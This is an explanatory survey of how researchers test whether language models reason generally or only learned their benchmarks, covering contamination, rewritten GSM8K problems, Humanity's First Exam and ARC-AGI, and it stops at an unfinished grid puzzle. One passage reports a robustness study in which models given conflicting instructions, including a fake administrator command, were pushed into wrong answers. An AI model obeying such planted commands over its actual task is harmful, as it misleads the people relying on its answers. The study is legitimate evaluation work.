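# Measuring whether language models reason generally or have only learned the benchmarks

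## What general reasoning means, and why a benchmark score does not show it

General reasoning is the ability to draw correct conclusions about problems unlike those a system was trained on, across subjects and without practice in each one. People disagree about whether language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have this ability. The usual evidence is scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can come from one ability that carries over from algebra to law to scheduling, or from many separate skills if the developers happened to train the ones the benchmark tests.

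As of December 2026, many older benchmarks leave the best models little room to improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, says leading models score above 90% on MMLU (undergraduate-level exam questions) and above 80% on GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Its evidence ends before December 2025, and part of its list of things AI cannot do is now out of date. The list included problems that need novel insight, but during 2026 AI systems proved several famous open theorems. It also included hallucination, in which a model presents plausible false statements as true, and this remains a problem.

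### How a language model learns to reason

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) throughout a vast amount of text. The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. Most developers disclose little about the text they use, so the best view of this process comes from a smaller model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) published every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first stage used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The next used 100 billion tokens chosen to improve performance in code, mathematics and general-knowledge questions, and these already included examples of written-out reasoning. Practice in the subjects that benchmarks cover therefore starts before any stage that developers label as reasoning training.

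The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates worked answers. Each example contains a question, a line of reasoning and a final answer. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the log-probability of the whole expert answer, which is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the question and the tokens before it. This is the same next-token prediction as before, but on a much narrower range of text.

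In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating existing text, an automatic check scores them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. The check may compare a number with the known answer or run a program against test cases. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a simple version. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, and each attempt receives an "advantage", which is its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by their standard deviation. Suppose four attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and twelve are wrong and get 0 (ignoring a separate reward for layout). The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the right attempts and lowers it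 for those in the wrong ones. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

DeepSeek's instructions required the model to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the answer. During training, accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains of thought grew longer. A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates why the writing helps. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until someone grinds it and stays dry until it drowns. A model that responds immediately answers "a sugar cube" and then has to explain away the fact that sugar is white. A reasoning model checks a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against each line and chooses coffee.

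This method only works where answers can be checked easily and reliably. Mathematics and programming allow this, as does formal logic, the study of inferences that hold because of their form alone. For example, if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C, whatever the letters stand for. The strictest check is a proof checker, a program such as Lean that verifies each step of a proof written in a formal language. Nothing comparable exists for a legal opinion or a historical argument. Models therefore get most of this practice in subjects where answers are easy to check, and how far the benefit extends to other subjects is an open question. DeepSeek's accuracy check also covered only the final answer, so a faulty argument that reached the right number by chance received the same reward as a sound one.

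### Three things people mean by "general"

General reasoning can mean transfer across subjects, as when training in mathematics makes a model better at law. It can also mean success on new problems, especially out-of-distribution ones, which are unlike the data the model trained on. A third meaning, from *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), is efficiency in learning new skills.

Chollet bases his argument on the difference between having a skill and acquiring one. When a person plays chess well, we can infer intelligence, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used some broader ability to learn it. We cannot make the same inference about a machine, because developers can give it skill by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying more training data. Chollet's extreme example is a lookup table that stores situations with good responses and handles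 a new situation by finding the most similar stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but its ability to generalise would still depend entirely on its rule for judging similarity, which extra data would not improve.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what it knew at the start (priors), how much it practised (experience) and how far the test situations differ from the practice (generalization difficulty). To make this measurable, he separates the learner from what it produces. In a training phase, the learner meets situations from a task, gets feedback, and produces a "skill program" for that task. In an evaluation phase, the skill program is frozen and faces new situations without the learner's help. The program's score measures skill, while the learner's intelligence depends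 on how much skill it got out of its priors and practice. If two learners start with the same knowledge and practise the same amount on tasks they could not know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

A problem can be new to a system but familiar to its developers, who may have prepared the system for problems of that kind. Chollet therefore asks for "developer-aware" generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. This is hard to establish for today's language models because outsiders rarely know what the developers prepared them for.

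OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, shows that a system can do well on one of the three meanings and poorly on the others. It beat top human players, and since no two matches unfold alike, it had some success on new problems. But its transfer was limited, since according to Chollet it could play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of more than 100 characters. It also learned far less efficiently than humans do, needing 45,000 years of play. Even its success on new problems had limits, because within days of its public release, players well below champion level found strategies that beat it reliably.

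Chollet does not present his definition as the only correct one, and others have questioned it. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything people mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems meet them trivially, while Chollet's, once tied to the ARC-AGI puzzles that put it into practice, may be so narrow that the test measures aptitude for one class of puzzle. The objection about narrowness seems to apply more to the puzzles than to the definition, which does not fix the range of tasks. It does show why no single test can establish whether a model reasons generally, however carefully its designers guard against practice.

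### What a score can and cannot support

Psychologists have long had to measure things that nobody can observe directly, such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine the construct validity of 445 language-model benchmarks. For each benchmark, the review identified the phenomenon it targets, the task that stands in for the phenomenon, the metric that scores the task, and the claim its makers draw from the result. Most papers (78.2%) defined their phenomenon, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

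Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, as their worked example. The phenomenon being measured is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to write a short answer, and the metric is an exact match with the right number. They judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics. The score is misleading when people read it as a measure of logical reasoning in general, which the questions do not sample.

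A low score on an unusual test is also hard to interpret. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong results on established reasoning benchmarks had difficulty with tasks in invented languages. Either the new tasks require something other than reasoning, or some of the old benchmarks require less reasoning than their names suggest. The paper argues for the second explanation, on the ground that most of what people call reasoning involves abstracting from meaning. That is plausible, but the scores alone are consistent with both explanations.

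The best-known reason a score can be misleading is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. Developers search for it, but a thorough search takes a lot of work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a search that compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items to find identical passages, near-duplicates and overlaps in meaning. Overlaps in meaning are the hardest to catch. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many reworded duplicates of test questions in Olmo 3's training data, even though the Olmo team tried hard to filter them out. In controlled experiments, training on such duplicates raised accuracy on MuSR, a test of reasoning over short stories, by up to 22 percentage points, while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. But with MBPP,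 a programming test, the gains extended to HumanEval, another programming test.

Training on duplicates also raised scores on held-out questions from the same benchmark. Memory for particular answers cannot explain that gain. The wider problem is that a model can practise a type of question without ever seeing the test. Chollet made this point in 2019 about benchmarks that combine many tasks. If developers know the tasks in advance, they can prepare for each one, and adding tasks does not change what the benchmark measures. Keeping the test secret may not help much either. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found no meaningful difference between public and private test sets in how quickly they stop separating the best models, but only four of its 60 benchmarks were private, so this is weak evidence.

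Some questions contain shortcuts that let a model reach the answer without the reasoning the question is supposed to require. Multiple-choice options, for example, can give the answer away. AIME problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy because candidates sit the competition without calculators, and Bean and colleagues note that success on such problems would not predict success with larger numbers. Scores can also understate a model's reasoning. About a fifth of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed demand a particular output format, and a model that reasons correctly can lose marks for failing to produce it.

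Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near the highest observed and too close together to tell the models apart. Their index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. A value near 1 means that the gap is small compared with its uncertainty. Suppose the best model scores 95% on a test of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 92%. The method calculates the uncertainty as if the test had only √400 = 20 questions, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the analysis. The uncertainty is then about 7.8 percentage points, R is about 0.39 and the index is about 0.86, which counts as high saturation.

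By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, but that count depends heavily on how the index weights questions. If all 400 questions in the example above had full weight, the index would fall to about 0.05. When the researchers gave every question full weight across their data, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category.

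Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, applied a cruder criterion, a score of at least 80%, to 52 benchmarks in the published results of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Models had reached that score on 27 of them. Of the remaining 25 benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024.

A saturated benchmark, where models cluster near the top, can still be a good one. If the test was valid, those models have mastered the task, which is progress. But the same scores are little evidence of reasoning if the test was contaminated or full of shortcuts, and the scores alone cannot show which is the case.

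### Two hypotheses and where they part

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Deveci and Ataman observed this within each type of reasoning they studied. The broader pattern may arise because one underlying ability drives a model's results across unrelated tasks (the common-ability hypothesis) or because developers train many separate skills at once (the many-skills hypothesis).

In an analogy from Chollet, a group of people tested on sprinting, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws will get correlated results, partly because of shared causes such as lung capacity. But coaching some of them in every event, and leaving the others alone, would also produce a correlation. Language models are likewise trained on many skills at once. The later training data for Olmo 3, for example, targets mathematics, coding, instruction following and conversation within one programme. A correlation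 between scores therefore cannot show whether models reason generally or have only learned the benchmarks until someone rules out this kind of training as the cause.

They do predict different things elsewhere. A variant, in the table, is a rewritten version of a problem that needs the same reasoning.

| Kind of evidence | If one common ability drives results | If many separate skills drive results |
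|---|---|---|
| Rewritten problem | Accuracy on variants stays close to accuracy on the originals | Accuracy falls, and falls further as the variant departs from practised forms |
| Unfamiliar task | Models that lead on known tests also do well here, with little or no practice | Scores start low and rise after developers train for that kind of task |
| Statistical study of many models | One factor accounts for most differences, even on tasks nobody trained for | Several factors appear, or a single factor that reflects how much training each model had |
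| Training experiment | Practice in one subject improves distant subjects | Gains stay in the practised subject and its near neighbours |

These predictions describe tendencies, and a mixed result is quite possible. A model could have a real but weak common ability and a large stock of trained skills. The rows also differ in how strong their evidence is. Accuracy may fall on rewritten problems only because the rewriting made them harder. An unfamiliar task doesn't stay unfamiliar for long, because developers begin to train for it once it attracts attention. Statistical studies have to deal with the coaching problem directly.

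Training experiments come closest to isolating general reasoning, because the experimenter chooses what to train the model on, but the experimenter must also know what was in its earlier training data. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open experiments in reinforcement learning start from models whose training data is undisclosed. If that data contains the test questions, spurious rewards, which do not depend on whether an answer is correct, can raise the score as much as true ones. To avoid this problem, they released a set of models whose entire training history is public, along with reinforcement-learning questions from which they had removed overlaps with the earlier data.

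## Rewritten problems: do models still answer when the wording or numbers change?

Researchers take problems from a benchmark, change their names, numbers, order or details, and compare a model's accuracy on the rewritten and original versions. Accuracy should drop if the model has memorised the answers or learned to recognise particular wordings, but not if it has learned the method.

The table applies such changes to one problem, adapted from *GSM-Symbolic* by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024). Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday. How many kiwis does he have? The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

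| Change | Rewritten problem | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Names | Sofia picks plums, in the same amounts | 190 |
| Numbers | Oliver picks 37 on Friday, 65 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday | 37 + 65 + 74 = 176 |
| Order | The sentence about Sunday comes first | 190 |
| Irrelevant detail | Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average | 190 |
| Extra step | Oliver then sells half of his kiwis | 95 |
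| Impossible premise | Oliver then gives away 250 of his kiwis | None, because he has only 190 |

Changing a problem's names, numbers or order, or adding an irrelevant detail, does not change the reasoning needed to solve it. Adding a step makes the problem harder, so a lower score may reflect only the added difficulty. If the premise is impossible, the model has to detect that no number is correct.

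### New problems of the same kind

Researchers can also write new problems to the same specification as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Annotators working for the data company Scale AI saw three GSM8K problems at a time and wrote new ones of similar difficulty, without help from a language model. Other annotators then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the answers differed. They also matched the sizes of the answers to those in GSM8K, because larger numbers alone can cause errors. The resulting set, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems.

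Comparing scores on GSM8K and GSM1k only works if the new GSM1k problems are no harder than the old ones. When people saw four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems or 4.36 GSM1k problems. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

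Accuracy on the new problems in GSM1k was up to 8% lower than on GSM8K. The gap appeared in nearly every size and release of two model families, Phi and Mistral. Models that gave a higher probability to the exact text of GSM8K questions tended to have larger gaps (a squared rank correlation of 0.36), which suggests contamination, meaning that the questions were in their training data. But the strongest models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, had little or no gap. Even contaminated models were doing more than recalling answers, since Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6% but it still solved over half of the new problems.

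Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap. Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data of only its largest model, so Zhang and colleagues lean towards the view that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if it has seen the test. The result is equally consistent with a general reasoning ability and with a well-practised skill in school arithmetic.

### Templates and irrelevant details

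Mirzadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates whose names and numbers could be changed, with rules to keep the answers sensible. They filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 questions, and tested 25 models, from small ones whose weights anyone can download to OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview. For 21 of the 25, accuracy on the original questions was towards the high end of the range across the 50 sets. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names did.

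The researchers also pointed out how much scores varied between sets. For the open model Gemma 2 9B, the best and worst sets were more than 12 percentage points apart. Chance alone could produce a gap that large. If a model has an 80% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its scores have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. The spread still shows that these models could not solve every problem of a familiar type every time.

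Another experiment added clauses to problems so that they took more steps to solve. For example, a 60-minute phone call costs $31 if the first 10 minutes are $0.60 each and the rest are $0.50. If the price falls again to $0.30 after 25 minutes, the call costs $24, and a 25% discount on bills above $10 brings it down to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and the drops got larger. Mirzadeh and colleagues thought this fitted pattern matching better than formal reasoning, since the work needed grows only steadily as clauses are added. They acknowledged that one clause can add more than one step, which weakens the argument.

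The famous result came from adding irrelevant details to the problems. When a problem mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted five and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini. First showing a model eight worked versions of the same question without the irrelevant remark generally did not restore accuracy. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models were not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead tried to replicate reasoning steps from their training data. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

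### What a second analysis of the templates found

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the 25 models on the changed names and numbers. Their main concern was that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent tests. If a model finds a template hard, it will probably get many of the versions wrong. They therefore fitted this equation for each model:

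log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·V + u

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, V is 1 for a rewritten question and 0 for an original, and u adjusts for the difficulty of each template. A negative b means that rewriting lowers accuracy after adjusting for template difficulty. To check how much b depended on the particular 100 templates, the researchers drew 100 of them at random, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They repeated this 2,000 times and counted the effect as significant if fewer than 2.5% of the fits gave b the opposite sign from the original estimate.

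Only eight of the 20 models passed the 5% significance threshold. That count isn't corrected for testing 20 models, but it is still well above the one or so false alarms expected if rewriting had no effect. The other 12 models could also have been affected, since 100 original questions may be too few to detect a small drop. Most models' scores did move in the same direction in the Apple study, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because all the models answered the same questions, and any fault in those questions would affect them all.

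The rewritten questions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range of numbers did not increase significantly. Długosz and colleagues scored each question by adding up the base-10 logarithms of its numbers, so each extra digit adds about one. With 44 and 58, the kiwi problem scores 1.64 + 1.76 = 3.40. With 440 and 580, it would score 5.40, although the reasoning is the same. When Długosz and colleagues added this score to the equation, the effect of rewriting was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

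They also changed the worked examples that each model saw before the question. Two new formats reworded the solutions, one of them with headings for the given quantities and the goal. Two others had the model write a short program, so that a computer did the arithmetic. For five of the eight models, rewriting the problems had no significant effect in any of the four formats. The effect remained significant in some formats for Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Phi-3.5-mini, though only barely for Phi-3.5-mini (p = 0.0495).

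The pattern of failures differed between models. Phi-2's accuracy gap disappeared when a computer did the calculations, which suggests the model was weak at arithmetic. Gemma 2B's disappeared when the format made it list the quantities first, so it may have been losing track of what each number referred to. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except learned patterns. Llama 3 8B's gap also disappeared in the reworded formats, but its accuracy fell sharply and it often gave no answer.

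So the claim that changing names and numbers exposes a general lack of reasoning looks too strong, even for 2024. But the new analysis covers only older open-weight models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and leaves out OpenAI's models. It also did not retest the effect of adding irrelevant details, which had caused the largest drops in accuracy.

### Whether the irrelevant details were irrelevant

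*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) retested questions with irrelevant details on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its versions of these questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new details for 945 questions. Accuracy fell by about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked the new details and judged them truly irrelevant in only 117 questions. On those 117, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no fall.

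One detail that failed the check said that a reviewer had reclassified three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers, which might well lead a careful reader to change the total. A detail that passed described a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more, in a question about a smaller purchase. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from models sensibly using information that the question's author meant them to ignore.

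In the Apple paper, irrelevant details cut GPT-4o's accuracy from 94.9% to 63.0%. This fall disappeared in the retest, which used the version of GPT-4o that was current when the paper came out, so progress in AI cannot explain the difference.

The retest doesn't settle the matter. With only 117 questions, it could miss a real drop of a few points. A second model used as a judge accepted 36% of the details as irrelevant, rather than 12%, so the line between irrelevant and ambiguous wasn't firm. Accuracy held up on its selection too, however. Some of the original failures do look like mistakes, since most people would still count a small kiwi.

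### Newer models and harder variants

Changing names and numbers has a small effect on a newer model. Kutakh (2026), in *Reasoning, Code, or Both*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a thousand pairs of original and rewritten questions. Accuracy was 97.9% on the originals and 96.6% on the rewritten ones. Eighteen questions went from right to wrong, and five went from wrong to right. Having the model write programs did not reduce the drop, which was 1.7 points with a single program and 1.4 points with step-by-step programming. The differences between methods could be due to chance.

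At this level, faulty questions can account for a noticeable share of the errors. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) checked for faults by reading every template that Claude Opus 4.8 got wrong. One question asked how much more likely a die was to show a number above 3 than to show two even numbers in a row. The probabilities are one half and one quarter, so "twice as likely" and "25 percentage points" are both defensible. After correcting such faults, they translated the templates into 15 languages and tested open-weight models. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English, although the mathematics is the same. In these models, at least, the ability to solve a problem depended heavily on how much training text was available in that language.

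Random variants can also make a model look more reliable than it is, because they may miss the ones the model gets wrong. In *LPDS*, Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026) searched for such variants. In one template, a cook peels a certain number of shrimps a minute and sautés them in batches. If she peels 6 a minute and sautés 30 in 10 minutes, 90 shrimps take 90/6 = 15 minutes to peel and 3 × 10 = 30 minutes to cook, or 45 minutes in all. The search changes one slot at a time (the name, the food or a number) and keeps the versions on which the model's response differs most from its responses to versions it got right.

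Llama 3.2 3B lost 17.6% of its accuracy on the variants this search explored, compared with 9.7% on random ones. Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger model, lost 9.0% compared with 2.2%. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest loss, at 2.3%. The search works partly by finding responses that have already gone wrong, so these figures are a poor estimate of everyday accuracy. They do show that a model with a small average drop can still fail on particular combinations of names and numbers. None of the models tested was a 2026 frontier model.

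Training can also reduce this weakness. Mondorf and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the hardest variants from some templates and tested it on others. Accuracy on those other templates rose from 69% to 83%. Stable accuracy on variants therefore rules out memorised answers but does not rule out the many-skills hypothesis, because training can teach a model to solve rewritten word problems as a separate skill.

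### Turning up the pressure step by step

Most of these tests make one kind of change at one strength. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 questions as Apple but changed them in seven ways, at up to five strengths each. Six of the changes keep the right answer the same: paraphrase, typing errors, altered layout, irrelevant sentences, extra background and conflicting instructions. The seventh makes the question unanswerable. Golsefid gave the 4,473 tests that passed automatic checks to o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o-mini and Phi-4-mini.

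Golsefid defines a model's collapse point as the lowest level of change at which its accuracy falls below 80% of its accuracy on the unchanged questions. For o4-mini, which scored 0.98 on the unchanged questions, the threshold is 0.784. No model collapsed under paraphrase or altered layout at any level. Only Phi-4-mini collapsed under typing errors, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under irrelevant sentences and extra background. These effects are milder than those reported in earlier work, such as a study Golsefid cites which found that reordering a problem's premises could cut accuracy on deductive reasoning by over 30%.

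All four models did far worse when given conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. This drop may have little to do with reasoning, because a model that obeys a command to use the wrong operation may still have understood the problem.

On unanswerable questions, the four models recognised missing information 92% to 95% of the time and recognised fabricated evidence 78% to 90% of the time. When the premise was impossible, three of them noticed only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise did the arithmetic and gave a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest of the four on ordinary questions, noticed 47% of the time.

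The weakest model was the best at noticing impossible premises, which suggests that noticing them depends on more than reasoning ability. The instructions may partly explain the results, because they told every model to return a final numerical answer, and training that gives no credit for abstaining could also push models to answer anyway. Golsefid also used a language model to do the scoring and did not check its judgements against people's. Even so, failing to notice that Oliver cannot give away more kiwis than he has is closer to a failure of reasoning than getting a problem wrong because a name changed.

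### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, November 2026) applied the same idea to the newest models, using questions that most people find easy. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, order or appearance but keep the task the same. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Images appear in 79 of the families, and the other 57 use only text.

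The researchers kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and a variant only if at least one of seven models failed it. An original also had to be simple and relatable, and a strong model's failure on it had to be surprising. This left 315 families. Four people then tried each original without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers dropped 64 families because fewer than three people solved the original. They removed another 115 after checking for ambiguous questions and wrong answers. The final exam therefore tests models where they are weak, so a model's score doesn't show how often it fails on everyday questions. Of the 18 models in the main results, 16 came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts.

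Each model answered each prompt six times. The scoring uses two measures that pull in opposite directions. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct, and pass^k is the probability that all k are correct. If c of n attempts were correct, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, then for k = 4:

pass@4 = 1 − C(n − c, 4) / C(n, 4)

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(n, 4)

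Suppose a model gets a prompt right in 5 of 6 attempts. There are C(6, 4) = 15 ways to pick four of the six. Every one includes a correct answer, so pass@4 is 1. Only C(5, 4) = 5 avoid the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15 = 1/3. Accuracy, or pass@1, is 5/6, about 83%.

The family versions combine the four prompts, with j standing for each prompt in turn:

family pass@4 = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − pass@4ⱼ)

family pass^4 = ∏ⱼ pass^4ⱼ

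Family pass@4 is the probability of at least one success in 16 attempts, four on each prompt. Family pass^4 is the probability that all 16 succeed. Suppose a model attempts each of the four prompts six times and makes one mistake. It is right in 23 of 24 attempts, or 96% of the time. Its family pass^4 is 1 × 1 × 1 × 1/3 = 1/3, because four attempts drawn at random from the six on the prompt with the mistake have a 1/3 chance of all being correct.

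The five best models had these results:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | Family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 98.4% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 94.9% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Family pass@4 was 100% for each of the top five, and Kelly and colleagues infer that models rarely fail these tasks because they lack the underlying ability. But this measure is very generous, because a model could fail three of the four prompts every time and still score 100% for the family. On questions with only a few possible answers, one of the 16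 attempts may also succeed by luck. Ordinary pass@4 is a better guide, and by that measure each of these models almost always fails on about 2% to 3% of prompts.

### Missing reasoning, misread input or random slips

Inconsistent answers could come from missing reasoning, misreading the question or picture, or random slips, and each leaves a different pattern of failures. A model that lacks the reasoning for a task should fail most of the four prompts in a family, since they all need the same reasoning. This mostly did not happen. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one failed prompt. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures on different prompts were unrelated, its family pass^4 (the share of families with all four prompts answered correctly) would be about 0.938⁴, or 77.4%. The actual figure was 80.5%, so failing one prompt did little to predict whether the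 model would fail another.

Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others, as random slips should produce. The other half came from prompts that a model failed on all six attempts. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were of this repeatable kind, since its pass@4 and pass^4 differ by less than half a percentage point. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt, whereas random slips should fall on different prompts in different models. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and few had trouble with the other three.

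Misreading the picture is the best explanation for these repeatable failures. A second language model sorted the wrong answers by cause and attributed 73% of them to visual perception. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Another model repeated the sorting, agreed on 84% of cases and attributed almost the same share to perception, though people only spot-checked the labels. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason at length instead of briefly raised its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. This also suggests misreading, because longer reasoning can catch a slip in a calculation but helps little if the model has misread the picture.

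Most of the exam's failures are therefore weak evidence against general reasoning, which concerns what a model concludes from what it has taken in. The exceptions are the 8% of wrong answers in which the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed the altered detail, as the many-skills hypothesis would predict. That share depends on how many such puzzles the exam contains, so it is a poor measure of how common these errors are in general. The exam also has only 18 families on reasoning and language. GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 on them was 88.9%, slightly below its score on vision, but with so few families the true figure could be between about 72% and 100%.

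The comparison with people is also incomplete, because each person tried each original only once and nobody tried the variants. People answered the originals correctly 90.8% of the time, typically in about a minute, and the researchers attributed all their errors to the people rather than the questions. Someone who answered every prompt with 90.8% accuracy, making errors at random, would get all 16 attempts right only about 21% of the time. Real people would probably do better, since many of their errors would fall on the same few questions and they would remember earlier answers. People and models also found different tasks hard. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while counting objects was easy for people and hard for models.

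## Unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI and other tests built to resist prior practice

Training can teach a model to handle rewritten word problems, so a steady score on them is limited evidence of general reasoning. A stronger test would use tasks that neither the model nor its developers had practised. The best-known attempt is ARC-AGI, a series of visual puzzles and games that Chollet began in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficient learning. The ARC Prize Foundation (ARC Prize), which Chollet co-founded, now runs it.

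In March 2026 the best models scored below 1% on the newest version, ARC-AGI-3. By November one model had scored 100%. The rise came partly from better models and partly from a change in how much of their own reasoning the models could retain during a game. Developers may also have trained their models for the test, but outsiders cannot check whether they did.

### How designers keep a task unfamiliar

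The simplest precaution is to keep the questions secret. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the paper that introduced the test, describes 135 games. Anyone can play 25 of them. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models through their developers' servers, which carries a small risk of leaks. It reserves the remaining 55 for a competition whose rules bar the competing programs from using the internet.

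Keeping test questions private does little good if they closely resemble public ones. ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public puzzles for each private one, which gave developers plenty to practise on. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers kept most games private, made the private ones harder, and gave them rules that overlap little with those of the public games.

Each game also has to differ from existing video games and from the rest of the set. Under the designers' practical check, two games are probably too similar if, for example, each can be solved by its own 200-line program but a single program of 200 lines or fewer could solve both.

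The games require very little learned knowledge. A player needs to understand that objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. The designers left out letters, numbers, pictures of recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go".

Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize considered it for inclusion only if at least two of them completed every level. When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means that each game met this threshold, not that a typical person can solve them all.

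### A grid puzzle

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of grid puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns each input into its output, and applies that rule to a new input. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours, which language models usually receive as a number. The table shows a much smaller puzzle in the same format, in which 0 is an empty cell and a slash separates rows.

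| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0 3 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 6 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 3 6 |
| Second example | 2 0 0 / 0 0 5 / 8 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 2 0 0 / 8 0 5 |
| Test | 4 7 0 / 1 7 0 / 0 0 9 | ? |

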